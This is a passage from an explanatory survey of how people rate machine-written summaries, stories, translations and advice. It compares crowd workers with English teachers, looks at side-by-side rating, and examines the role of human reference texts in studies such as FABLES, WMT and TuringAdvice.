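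Clause-by-clause rating is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated the effect of having each rater judge only a random half of the clauses. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the one from the full set (Kendall's τ between 0.78 and 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical summaries, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than a single overall score. Sampling also works only when errors are common, because a rater who sees half the clauses will miss a single serious mistake half the time.

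They also highlighted the source passages most relevant to each clause, to save raters from searching for them. In a test with 50 planted errors, raters were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them. The highlights helped raters judge the first few clauses faster, but they soon knew the story well enough not to need them. Nearly all the raters said they had to read the whole source first, to follow the plot and work out whom a pronoun referred to.

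This method checks only whether the claims are true. Every clause counts equally, so a wrong name for a minor character lowers the score as much as a wrong ending. Krishna and colleagues considered weighting clauses by importance, but noted that importance is hard to define consistently and depends on the reader. A completely faithful summary can also leave out the main event and still get full marks.

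### Summaries of whole books

A rater can read a 5,000-word story to judge its summary, but reading a whole novel for that purpose is rarely practical. Many people have already read famous novels, but a language model has probably seen summaries of those in its training data. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by recruiting 14 people who had recently read, for pleasure, novels published in 2023 or 2024. They bought electronic copies of 26 of those books and had five language model systems summarise each one.

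GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The reader of each book marked every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, with a reason and, where possible, a quotation. Checking the claims took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, on top of the time the reader had spent on the novel. Readers marked about 91% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, as faithful, compared with 69% for the weakest, Mixtral.

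Even people who knew the book often had to do more than find a sentence to check a claim. About half the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute, such as working out from several scenes that two characters weren't in conflict. Claims about themes were also hard to document. One reader could tell at once whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism, but struggled to find a quotation to prove it.

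In free comments on each set of claims, the readers also criticised the choice of content. Depending on the model, they said that between 52% and 85% of summaries left out something important, most often a key event. In at least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, they also found too much emphasis on the end of the book. A rater who checked only whether the claims were true to the book would have missed both faults. But only one reader judged the summaries of each book, so we can't tell from these figures whether another reader would have objected to the same omissions.

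For summaries of fiction, a few of the factual checks were matters of opinion. Kim, Chang and colleagues classed about 7% of the unfaithful claims as subjective. One summary said that a character was torn between protecting someone and confronting his own past. The reader rejected this claim because the character never seemed to make a real effort to confront his past, but another reader could use the same scenes to defend it.

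## Crowd workers and English teachers rating the same stories

A reader who rejects a claim about a novel can point to scenes in the book, but a rater scoring a new story has only the story and a one-line prompt. The score therefore depends even more on who the rater is and how carefully they read. For years, researchers mostly used crowd workers as raters. Karpinska and colleagues tested this practice by giving the same stories to crowd workers and to English teachers.

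### What researchers left out

They began with 45 papers, published between 2018 and 2020 at three leading conferences on language processing, that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate open-ended text in English, including stories, puns, metaphors and sentences rewritten in another style. Of these papers, 32 omitted the qualifications workers needed, 35 omitted their pay and 14 omitted the number of raters. Only 11 mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

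Without these details, nobody can repeat a study or work out why two studies disagree. Where researchers did give them, they most often used three workers per text and a Likert scale from 1 to 5. Of the 24 papers with a five-point scale, 19 labelled only the two ends, so each worker had to decide what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

### 150 words of a story

Karpinska and colleagues copied this common design. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to one-line ideas, the same forum that supplied the exterminator prompt. In one prompt, "you" are one of ten legendary dentists who review every toothpaste, and the other nine are hunting you. Each prompt came with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that had been further trained on stories from the forum. They cut every story at the end of a sentence so that none was longer than 150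 words.

Raters scored four qualities from 1 to 5:

- grammar: how grammatically correct the text is
- coherence: how well the sentences fit together
- relevance: how well the story fits the prompt
- likability: how enjoyable the story is

Three workers scored each story, for $0.20 per story. Nobody could take part in more than one experiment, and every experiment started late on a weekday morning, Pacific time.

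Cutting the human and machine stories to equal length meant that raters rarely saw how a story ended. "Coherence" here refers to whether a few neighbouring sentences make sense together, which is much narrower than whether a plot works.

### Crowd workers on human-written stories

The first experiments used only the human-written stories, which Karpinska and colleagues expected to score well on everything except perhaps likability. They varied the rules for admitting workers. The strictest rules required an approval rate above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and a location in one of five English-speaking countries. They ran that version three times, on different days.

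| Average score (α in brackets) | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 4.05 (0.08) | 3.92 (0.02) | 3.66 (0.13) | 3.64 (0.02) |
| Strictest rules, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Strictest rules, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Strictest rules, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
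| Same record, other countries | 3.82 (0.03) | 3.45 (−0.01) | 3.25 (0.03) | 3.32 (−0.09) |

Even the highest α, 0.27 for relevance on day 1, is low, and on day 2 the workers agreed about as often as chance would predict on all four qualities. Average ratings for the same 200 stories also changed, with relevance falling from 3.71 on the first two days to 3.46 on the third.

Karpinska and colleagues describe this as variation between days, but it may instead reflect differences between workers. Each run used new workers, and a few people supplied more than half the ratings while most rated only one or two stories. Even in a run with many workers, the averages can therefore depend on a handful of people, and a different handful would give different results.

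### Thirteen seconds per story

Mechanical Turk's recorded task times are misleading because workers can accept several tasks at once and do them one after another. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story actually took an average of 22 seconds and a median of 13. Reading 150 words in 13 seconds requires a speed of almost 700 words a minute and leaves no time to answer four questions.

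They then removed the ratings of every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds. This excluded 42% of ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% depending on the experiment. Removing these ratings raised the average for coherence on day 2 from 3.92 to 4.33, but barely changed relevance and likability.

Even when workers needed a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks to take part, 35% of ratings still came from workers who were too fast. Approval rates can't identify careful readers because researchers who post tasks rarely reject work. By one estimate that Karpinska and colleagues cite, 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

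Paying per story encourages speed. At $0.20 each, someone who spends 55 seconds on a story earns about $13 an hour, and someone who spends 13 seconds earns about $55.

### The teachers' scores

Karpinska and colleagues next recruited three English teachers from their own contacts, because teachers regularly mark students' writing. Each received $125 to score all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set. The crowd workers who scored GPT-2's stories hadn't taken part in the earlier experiments.

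| Average score | Crowd: human (day 1) | Crowd: GPT-2 | Teachers: human | Teachers: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 4.11 | 3.82 | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on every quality except grammar, where GPT-2 was just as good. The crowd workers' results depended on which scores for the human stories the researchers compared with GPT-2's. Against the day 1 scores, GPT-2 was significantly worse on coherence and relevance; against day 2, on relevance and likability; and against day 3, only on coherence. Against the scores from the workers in other countries, GPT-2 scored higher than the human writers on grammar, coherence and relevance. The crowd showed only a limited ability to tell the two kinds of story apart, and a researcher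 who ran the study once could have reported almost any of these results.

In their text, Karpinska and colleagues misreport the crowd's scores for GPT-2's stories. They say that the teachers scored these stories lower than the crowd did for coherence (3.73 against 4.11), relevance (2.54 against 3.71) and likability (2.96 against 3.37). But these crowd scores are the day 1 scores for the human stories. The crowd gave GPT-2's stories 3.82, 3.44 and 3.42.

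With the correct figures, the teachers still rated GPT-2's stories lower than the crowd workers did, by 0.90 points on relevance and 0.46 on likability, but the gap on coherence shrinks from 0.38 to 0.09. The teachers distinguished human from machine stories on coherence better than the crowd workers did, mostly because they rated the human stories higher.

The teachers' training may not explain this. The same three teachers scored both sets, so by the time they reached GPT-2's stories they had 200 human stories to compare them with, while a crowd worker had none. Crowd workers who saw both kinds together also marked GPT-2 down. The order could also have mattered. All the human stories came first, so a teacher who became stricter with practice would have been stricter with GPT-2.

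### Looking for an author

The teachers spent an average of 69.8 seconds on each human story and 87.3 seconds on each GPT-2 story, which is 25% longer for texts of the same length. All three said they had struggled more with the GPT-2 stories.

The teachers found coherence easy to score in the human stories, most of which were largely coherent, but harder to score than any other quality in GPT-2's stories. Readers who meet an odd sentence in a story normally assume the writer had a reason for it, and read on or go back to find it. The teachers did this with GPT-2's stories, trying to work out what the author might have meant by the stranger passages, but the passages had no intended meaning. Each teacher had to decide how long to keep looking and how much credit to give a half-plausible explanation. Chhun and colleagues' crowd workers may have faced the same choice with the story in which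 "hell was a young man".

Relevance was the easiest quality to score in GPT-2's stories, because many of them quickly strayed from the prompt. To judge relevance, the teachers could compare each story with its prompt, although the prompt was only one line long.

The teachers needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate themselves, which is also a problem for crowd studies because most workers stop after one or two. Even the teachers had to adjust their scale again when they moved on to GPT-2's much weaker stories. They suggested showing both kinds of story together and writing a standard rubric. Castilho's translators also found their work tiring, but they could check a doubtful sentence against the English original to see what it should have said.

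### Agreement, quality by quality

Karpinska and colleagues report that even expert raters agreed less about machine-written text, though this holds only for some qualities and some groups of teachers. The researchers repeated the study with three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. Two years later, for *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) hired three more teachers on Upwork for a similar study of 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2.

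| Agreement (α) | First teachers: human | First teachers: GPT-2 | Upwork teachers: human | Upwork teachers: GPT-2 | Chiang and Lee: human | Chiang and Lee: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Coherence | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Relevance | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Likability | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

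Grammar is the only quality on which agreement clearly fell in all three groups. On relevance, the first teachers agreed much more about GPT-2's stories than about the human ones, and the share of stories that all three scored the same rose from 16% to 25.5%. This fits their remark that relevance was easy to judge. But among the Upwork teachers, α for relevance halved and the share of identical scores fell from 26.4% to 5%, and Chiang and Lee's teachers hardly agreed on relevance for either kind of story.

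The first teachers agreed exactly on the coherence score for 25% of the human stories and 13% of GPT-2's. Yet α was slightly higher for GPT-2's stories, because their scores were more spread out and fewer of the matches were likely to be luck.

Some disagreement came from how raters interpreted the questions. One of the English teachers in Chiang and Lee's study didn't count punctuation mistakes as grammar mistakes, so two careful raters could give the same story different grammar scores.

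Even so, all three groups gave the human stories higher average scores than GPT-2's for coherence, relevance and likability. (Two tables in the appendix with the Upwork results give different averages for some of these scores, such as 4.25 and 4.02 for the relevance of the human stories, but the order is the same in both.) Chiang and Lee's teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.78 for likability and GPT-2's 2.59, but they agreed less than chance would predict about which GPT-2 stories were more enjoyable. Both results are possible because the researchers calculated α separately for each kind of story, so a shared preference for human writing doesn't raise it.

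The absolute scores are much less stable. The Upwork teachers gave GPT-2 3.99 for coherence, a higher score than the crowd workers gave it. So teachers aren't always stricter than crowd workers, and comparing a 3.99 from one group with a 3.82 from another is not very informative.

Studies with better models also find that raters agree more about systems than about individual stories. In *EvolvR* (2025), four experts scored stories by several models, using Chhun and colleagues' ratings as a common reference. The experts' average scores for each model correlated above 0.91, but their scores for individual stories correlated at only about 0.49 to 0.59, with more agreement on relevance than on surprise.

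### Talking it over

Two of the first three teachers met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, ten written by humans and ten by GPT-2 for each quality except likability. They first scored each story again without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, rescoring resolved the disagreement because one of them had made a mistake the first time.

For the rest, each teacher explained their score to the other. Sometimes one knew something about the world that the other didn't. On grammar, they disagreed about slang, which one marked down as incorrect and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. On coherence, they again differed over how far to go in explaining the link between two sentences. They reached agreement on about 80% of the stories and attributed the remaining differences to one being stricter than the other.

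In the session, the teachers could explain most of their disagreements. The session is weaker evidence of how reliable a normal study would be, because the researchers chose the worst cases and because two people who talk until they agree no longer provide independent judgments. Discussing the 60 stories also took two meetings of about two hours each, about as long as a teacher had needed to score all 200 human stories.

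### What the ratings cost

Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with teachers from the researchers' own contacts and $262.50 with teachers from Upwork. But if 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings come from people who didn't read the story, a researcher has to buy about 1,030 ratings to end up with 600 usable ones, which raises the cost to around $250. That is more than the first group of teachers cost and only slightly less than the Upwork teachers. Karpinska and colleagues recommend using expert raters, such as linguists or language teachers, whenever possible.

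### Judging the form instead of the content

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at what crowd workers pay attention to. Each of 780 workers read five short passages of one kind (stories, local news or recipes) and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine passages came from GPT-2 or its much larger 2020 successor, GPT-3. Workers chose from four answers, ranging from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and explained each choice.

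The workers correctly identified whether a human or a machine wrote the text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was close to zero, and with GPT-3 they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time. They were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2.

| Correct answers | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3, after practice with examples |
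|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |

GPT-2 was easiest to catch in stories, the most open-ended of the three, and that advantage disappeared with GPT-3.

Clark and colleagues then sorted the reasons workers gave in 150 explanations. Of these reasons, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, 25% concerned content, and 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker took a spelling mistake as proof that a person had written the text, while another took it as proof that a machine had. Some assumed that a computer could know nothing about love. In one GPT-3 story, a pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, and a worker took this as a sign of a human author.

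The task was to identify the author, not to judge quality, and a dull text can still pass as human. But the raters' reasons help explain the crowd's scores in the other study. Even the teachers rated GPT-2's grammar as highly as the Reddit users', so a rater who looks mainly at grammar and style has little reason to prefer the human stories. The teachers preferred those stories for their relevance, coherence and enjoyment, which a rater can judge only by reading for meaning.

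Clark and colleagues also tried training the workers with written advice, three practice passages with answers, or three pairs of human and machine passages. The practice passages worked best, but they raised accuracy only to 55%. They also shifted workers' attention to more useful things, as half of the reasons workers gave now concerned content and only about a third concerned form.

### Keeping careless ratings out

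Karpinska and colleagues recommend that anyone who still uses crowd workers measure the actual time they spend on each story, limit how many stories each can rate, test their English and give them practice stories. The limit stops a few fast workers from supplying most of the data, but it needs to be combined with practice because it also stops careful workers before they have seen enough stories to calibrate their ratings.

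Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants for giving explanations that were vague, copied or didn't match their answers. Asking for reasons is a sensible way to check whether someone has read the text, but chatbots have probably made it less reliable. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that crowd workers widely use language models for writing tasks.

Hiring workers with a good record on the platform doesn't ensure consistent ratings either. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Chhun and colleagues admitted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, and agreement between raters was still low. Careless work also isn't always the workers' fault. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study of language research on Mechanical Turk in which about 28% of the tasks had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions, and workers rated 35% of the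 people posting tasks as paying poorly or very badly.

Researchers can no longer repeat these experiments on the same platform because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. Similar platforms remain, and people will feel pressure to work fast wherever they earn a small fee per task. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time Mechanical Turk worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had once signed up and that the work was typically underpaid.

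Some recent story studies have moved to longer contracts with fewer people. In *StoryAlign* (2026), students of English read every story for a prompt before scoring any, and a reviewer checked a random sample after every 50 groups of stories. The whole effort, including the software, cost about $10,000. The students were also told to make their scores clearly reflect differences in quality, which helps separate the stories but may exaggerate small differences.

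### When machine stories make sense

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, so the scores in both 2021 studies don't show how well current models write. The evidence about raters stays relevant for longer, but part of the teachers' success depended on GPT-2's weaknesses. They could mark a story down because it strayed from the prompt or because its sentences didn't fit together. Those two criteria no longer separate machine stories from human ones when the machine keeps to the prompt and writes coherently.

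Scores bunch at the top of the scale. In *Narrative-UFET*, average ratings for machine-written narratives ranged from 3.56 to 4.80 out of 5. Smaller differences between texts also take more ratings to detect. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation would take 10,000 perfect judgments. Story ratings are far from perfect, so they would probably need more.

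The remaining differences are often in how a story is built. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from similar premises. A program that ignored style and used only features such as plot, characters and the order of events separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The machine stories explained their themes too much and tended to have tidy plots with a single thread. The human stories jumped around in time more and left their main characters' choices more morally ambiguous.

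A 150-word extract can't show any of this. These stories averaged about 4,750 words. At the teachers' pace of roughly 70 seconds per 150 words, a rater would need about 37 minutes to rate one story and more than 120 hours to rate 200.

Giving raters more time wouldn't settle whether a difference is a fault. People who checked a sample of the program's answers to narrow questions about the stories, such as how often a story jumps in time, largely agreed with it (κ = 0.84). But two raters could agree that a plot has a single thread and still disagree about whether that makes the story worse. By contrast, nobody needed a theory of fiction to object to a GPT-2 story that no longer mentioned its dentists.

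Readers looked for the author's intention in GPT-2's stories and found none. Current models write more coherent stories, in which a reader can usually find a plausible purpose and may give the writer credit for it. Judging whether that purpose is interesting or merely obvious takes a different skill from spotting nonsense. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in machine-written stories, used students whom the researchers had trained in the relevant literary theory, because the task required reading between the lines. The researchers describe labelling characters in only 100 stories as very difficult, slow and expensive.

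Recognising machine text has also become a separate skill. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to identify articles by models such as GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used such models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles, but also mistook about half of the human ones for machine text. The majority vote of five people who often used the models for writing or editing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The researchers had picked four of the five for their high scores on the first 60 articles, but the group did just as well on the next 240.

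These were factual articles, and there is less evidence for fiction. In a pilot with Reddit stories, the inexperienced readers correctly identified 62.5% of the machine-written stories, partly because the human writers used capitals, swearing and abbreviations that the model didn't.

Readers can prefer a machine's writing without recognising it as a machine's. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study of poetry in which readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. A rater who does recognise the machine may mark a story down because a machine wrote it. Hiding the author's name, as Karpinska and colleagues did, no longer guarantees that an experienced rater won't know whether a person or a machine wrote the story.

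## Leaving the human-written text unrated

The crowd workers who scored GPT-2's stories in 2021 had no human stories to compare them with. Karpinska and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with new workers, who saw two stories together for each prompt, one by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, and scored both. The prompts, stories, questions and admission rules stayed the same.

| Average score | Human, rated alone (three days) | GPT-2, rated alone | Human, side by side | GPT-2, side by side |
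|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 to 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Relevance | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.37 to 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 |

When workers rated the stories side by side, the human stories scored significantly higher on every quality except grammar. The change came almost entirely from GPT-2's scores, which fell by 0.43 points for coherence and 0.74 for relevance. The human stories' scores did not rise, and their coherence score was lower than on any of the three earlier days, so this group of workers may have been slightly stricter. That could explain some of GPT-2's fall but not the gap between the two kinds of story, since the same people scored both.

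### What the second story changes

Karpinska and colleagues attribute the result to calibration. Most workers rated too few stories to settle on what a 2 or a 4 means, and someone who reads one incoherent story after another may become more generous. A human-written story from the same prompt immediately shows the worker what a better one looks like.

Relevance ratings changed the most, which is a little surprising because workers could see the prompt in both experiments. Apparently many of them didn't notice how far GPT-2's stories had strayed from the prompt, or didn't think it mattered, until they saw a story that followed it.

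Zouhar and colleagues tested a similar display for translations and connect it with psychological research on judging things together instead of separately. A rater who sees several versions learns the possible range of quality, and a mistake in one version helps the rater find mistakes in another.

The grammar scores support this explanation. Workers gave both kinds of story almost the same grammar score, as the English teachers had. If showing two texts simply encouraged workers to invent differences, they would probably have scored the grammar differently too.

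However, the workers didn't agree any more closely. α for the coherence of GPT-2's stories was 0.05 when workers saw them alone and 0.04 when they saw them beside human ones. Adding the human story made the averages more informative, but a single worker's score for a single story was still close to useless.

The teachers had told the two kinds of text apart without a side-by-side display. The crowd's gaps of 0.44 for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and 0.49 for likability were each about two-thirds as large as the teachers'.

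### A score with nothing to compare it to

GPT-2's coherence rating of 3.82, on a scale from 1 to 5, would mean little if published alone, because different groups of crowd workers rated the human stories anywhere from 3.45 to 4.11.

Having the same people rate a human text solves much of this problem. These are the coherence scores from four versions of the study:

| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2's stories | Gap |
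|---|---|---|---|
| First teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 0.65 |
| Upwork teachers | 4.55 | 3.99 | 0.56 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| Crowd workers, a different group for each kind | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 0.10 to 0.29 |

In the first three rows, where the same raters scored both kinds of story, GPT-2's score varies by 0.60 points, but its gap from the human score varies by only 0.21. All three groups rated GPT-2's stories less coherent than the Reddit users' stories.

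The last row shows that it isn't enough to have the human-written stories rated separately. When different workers rated each kind of story, the differences between the groups hid much of the difference between the stories.

Ranking has the same problem unless one of the candidates is a human text. Of the 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 23 used ranking.

### Why researchers leave it out

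It is hard to say how common the omission is. Karpinska and colleagues asked about "inclusion of ground truth" in each paper they surveyed, but they don't report how many papers included it. They do write that researchers often evaluate creative text without evaluating reference texts, and that most of those papers collected scores for machine text the way their own first GPT-2 experiment did.

They don't explain why, so the reasons below are inferences, although the sources support parts of them.

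The most obvious reason to leave the human text unrated is cost. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 for a task with one story and $0.35 for a task with two. For 200 prompts with three workers each, that is $120 or $210 before fees. They say that researchers choose Mechanical Turk to save money and time, but they don't give this as the reason the human text goes unrated. Cost is also a weaker reason when a study compares more systems. Adding a human story to a comparison of ten systems means rating one more text for every ten, so it should raise the cost by roughly 10%.

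Researchers probably also leave the human text unrated out of habit. In *TuringAdvice*, a study of machine-written advice, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) describe a field that mostly grades machines by how closely their output matches a predefined correct answer. If the human text defines what is correct, rating its quality seems pointless. Even Karpinska and colleagues call the human text "ground truth". They expected the human stories to score higher and called them a "pseudo upper bound", but unlike most of their predecessors, they tested that expectation.

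Open-ended tasks also often have no existing human-written text to rate. In machine translation, test sentences usually have a human translation already, because automatic metrics need a reference text. But if a researcher makes up a story prompt, no human story exists until someone writes one. Karpinska and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts from Reddit's writing forum that people had already answered.

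Finally, the human text may be the wrong length. Karpinska and colleagues cut the stories to 150 words, which gave the human and GPT-2 stories nearly the same average length, 134.5 and 137.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) respectively, but removed the endings of the longer human stories. If they had left the human stories whole, raters would have had to compare complete stories with fragments.

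### A translation ranked with the machines

WMT's raters score the human reference text in the same way as machine output, and WMT includes it in the ranking. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs in 2025. A group contains entries whose scores a statistical test can't separate.

The results varied widely by language. The human translation from English into Icelandic was alone in the top group and beat the best machine system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The human translation from English into Serbian was only in the fourth group. Different agencies produced the translations, which may explain some of the variation, and the organisers had deliberately chosen source texts that were hard to translate.

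A researcher can't find this out by asking a language model. The organisers also had two models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score the human translations. The models' average score for the Icelandic translation was 72.9, the second lowest of 13 language pairs, although human raters had scored it far above every machine translation. Command A, which its developers hadn't optimised for Icelandic, scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

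These ratings also matter for automatic metrics. Raters placed the Serbian reference below several machine systems, yet a metric based on similarity to that reference rewards systems for resembling it. Without the ratings, nobody would have had a reason to doubt the reference.

### References made by machines

For 2026, WMT changed how it obtained references, encouraging translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch and warning that many language pairs would have no human reference. In the data for its automatic scoring task, WMT (2026) labels each reference as human, post-edited (machine output that a person has corrected) or "pseudo" (produced automatically). Kanojia and colleagues, who built the pseudo-references, explain that human references are expensive, slow to produce and hard to supply for a growing number of languages.

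They built references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no reference involving a person. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates for each. Three automatic quality metrics scored every candidate without using a reference text. A program picked one candidate per document, and GPT-5.5 rewrote 29 of those choices.

The first version of the selection program seemed to pick a translation in the wrong language for 154 documents, usually fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Nine of these were false alarms, because the language checker mistook Indonesian for Malay. The metrics gave high scores to fluent text regardless of its language. Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, and the number of flagged documents dropped to zero.

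They then entered the result in the competition as if it were another system, so WMT's raters scored it without treating it as a standard. It averaged 75.8 out of 100 and came 13th of 44 when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, or 67.4 and 20th when they averaged within each document first. They also compared it with human work on exactly the same segments:

| Average score | Pseudo-reference | Human work |
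|---|---|---|
| Against translations from scratch (1,363 segments) | 78.0 | 83.7 |
| Against machine output that people had corrected (1,470 segments) | 74.7 | 80.5 |
| Against translations from scratch, spoken texts only (267 segments) | 69.2 | 83.4 |

Most of the loss came from the selection step. The pseudo-references that the program took from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 81.4, within about two points of the six strongest systems in the competition. Those it took from the smaller, openly available models averaged 65.2 and trailed the same six systems by 14 to 17 points. The quality metric used for selection had rated one of these smaller models, TranslateGemma, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

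The pseudo-references still worked for ranking systems automatically. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by how many short character sequences their output shared with a reference, then compared this ranking with the human raters' ranking. Kendall's τ was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with human translations of the same segments. One system, GPT-5.5, benefited unfairly. It had written 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest overlap with them, but came eighth with the human raters.

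A machine translation can replace a human one as input to a metric, at least with this metric and for the six language pairs where the substitution could be tested. It can't show how close machines are to human translators. For the ten pairs without human translations, the raters' scores show which system is best, but not whether a professional translator would have done better.

This is less of a problem in translation because WMT's scale describes each range of scores. A high score still means that a translation needs almost no further work, whether or not a person translated the same text. There is no comparable description of a story that needs no further work.

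### Advice compared with a person's

*TuringAdvice* builds the human-written text into its score. Zellers and colleagues took 200 situations recently posted on Reddit's advice forums. In one, an employee had to stay on the premises for a whole shift but wasn't allowed to eat in the building. For each situation, they collected the advice with the most votes from Reddit users and had each model write its own.

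Crowd workers saw the situation and two pieces of advice, one from the model and one from Reddit, without knowing which was which. They chose the more helpful one, then rated the other as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. A model's score was the percentage of situations in which its advice won, so 50% would mean its advice was as helpful as the top human advice.

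| Source of the advice | Wins against the top Reddit advice |
|---|---|
| Second most popular Reddit advice | 41% |
| T5, trained on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice | 14.5% |
| Grover, a smaller model | 4.5% |
| GPT-3, without that training | 4.0% |
| Old advice copied from the most similar earlier situation | 4.0% |
| Fixed template, such as a suggestion to get a lawyer immediately | 2.5% |

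The scores are easy to interpret without knowing anything about the raters. For example, T5's advice lost about six out of seven comparisons. Strict and lenient raters can both say which advice is better, so differences in strictness matter much less.

Zellers and colleagues added the second human entry to estimate the error in their measurement. If workers had chosen carelessly, they would have preferred both human and machine advice closer to 50% of the time. Instead, the second-best human advice came close to the best, and every model was far behind.

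Because each model's advice was compared with the best human advice, the score hardly separates the weak models. GPT-3 and the copied advice both scored 4.0%, but the follow-up questions showed that they failed in different ways. Workers rated about 10% of GPT-3's advice as dangerous, against 3% for T5, and the copied advice was often irrelevant but rarely nonsense. Agreement on these questions was good for open-ended text, with κ between 0.60 and 0.69.

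The method wasn't especially expensive, at $1.86 for each situation and model, or roughly $400 per model. But advice is easier to evaluate than fiction. The person who posted the problem wants it solved, which gives raters a purpose to judge against, and Reddit's votes had already identified a good answer. Raters mostly had to decide which advice would help, a more concrete question than which story is more enjoyable. The models are long out of date, so the table is evidence about the method, not about how well machines give advice now.

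### How good is the human text?

One objection to this is that a Reddit story isn't an upper bound on quality, so a machine that matches one has only matched an amateur. The stories are also cut short, and the first group of teachers gave them averages below 4 for likability and relevance, which leaves plenty of room for better ones.

The reference can also be worse than machine output. In two standard news datasets, the reference summaries scored below most of the machine summaries, and in the RATE study of English to Russian translation, two machine systems beat the human reference on accuracy. This will presumably happen more often as models improve.

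But these are all reasons to rate the human text. We know those references were weak only because raters judged them. A researcher who assumes the reference is excellent will read a machine's low similarity to it as a fault in the machine. The objection does rule out calling the human score a ceiling. It is better to describe that score as the one these raters gave to this kind of writer, and to say who the writer was.

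### Does showing two texts together exaggerate the difference?

The more serious objection is that a weak text may look worse than it is when shown next to a strong one. GPT-2's relevance score fell by almost a fifth of the scale's range when workers could see the human story.

Zouhar and colleagues tested for this effect in their English to Japanese study of ten translations, one of them human. They compared the scores the same translation received on screens with stronger versions and on screens with weaker ones. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points out of 100 on average, a consistent effect but a tiny one compared with the differences between systems.

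Showing translations together made their scores more alike. When raters saw three translations per screen, two translations of the same text differed by an average of 12.9 points if they shared a screen and 17.8 if they didn't. The gap between the best and worst systems was 18.7 points, compared with 22.4 when raters saw one translation at a time.

The display changed the position of the human translation, though:

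| Translations on screen | Human translation's score | Best machine's score | Human translation's rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 5th |
| 2 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 4th (tied) |
| 3 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 3rd |
| 4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 3rd |

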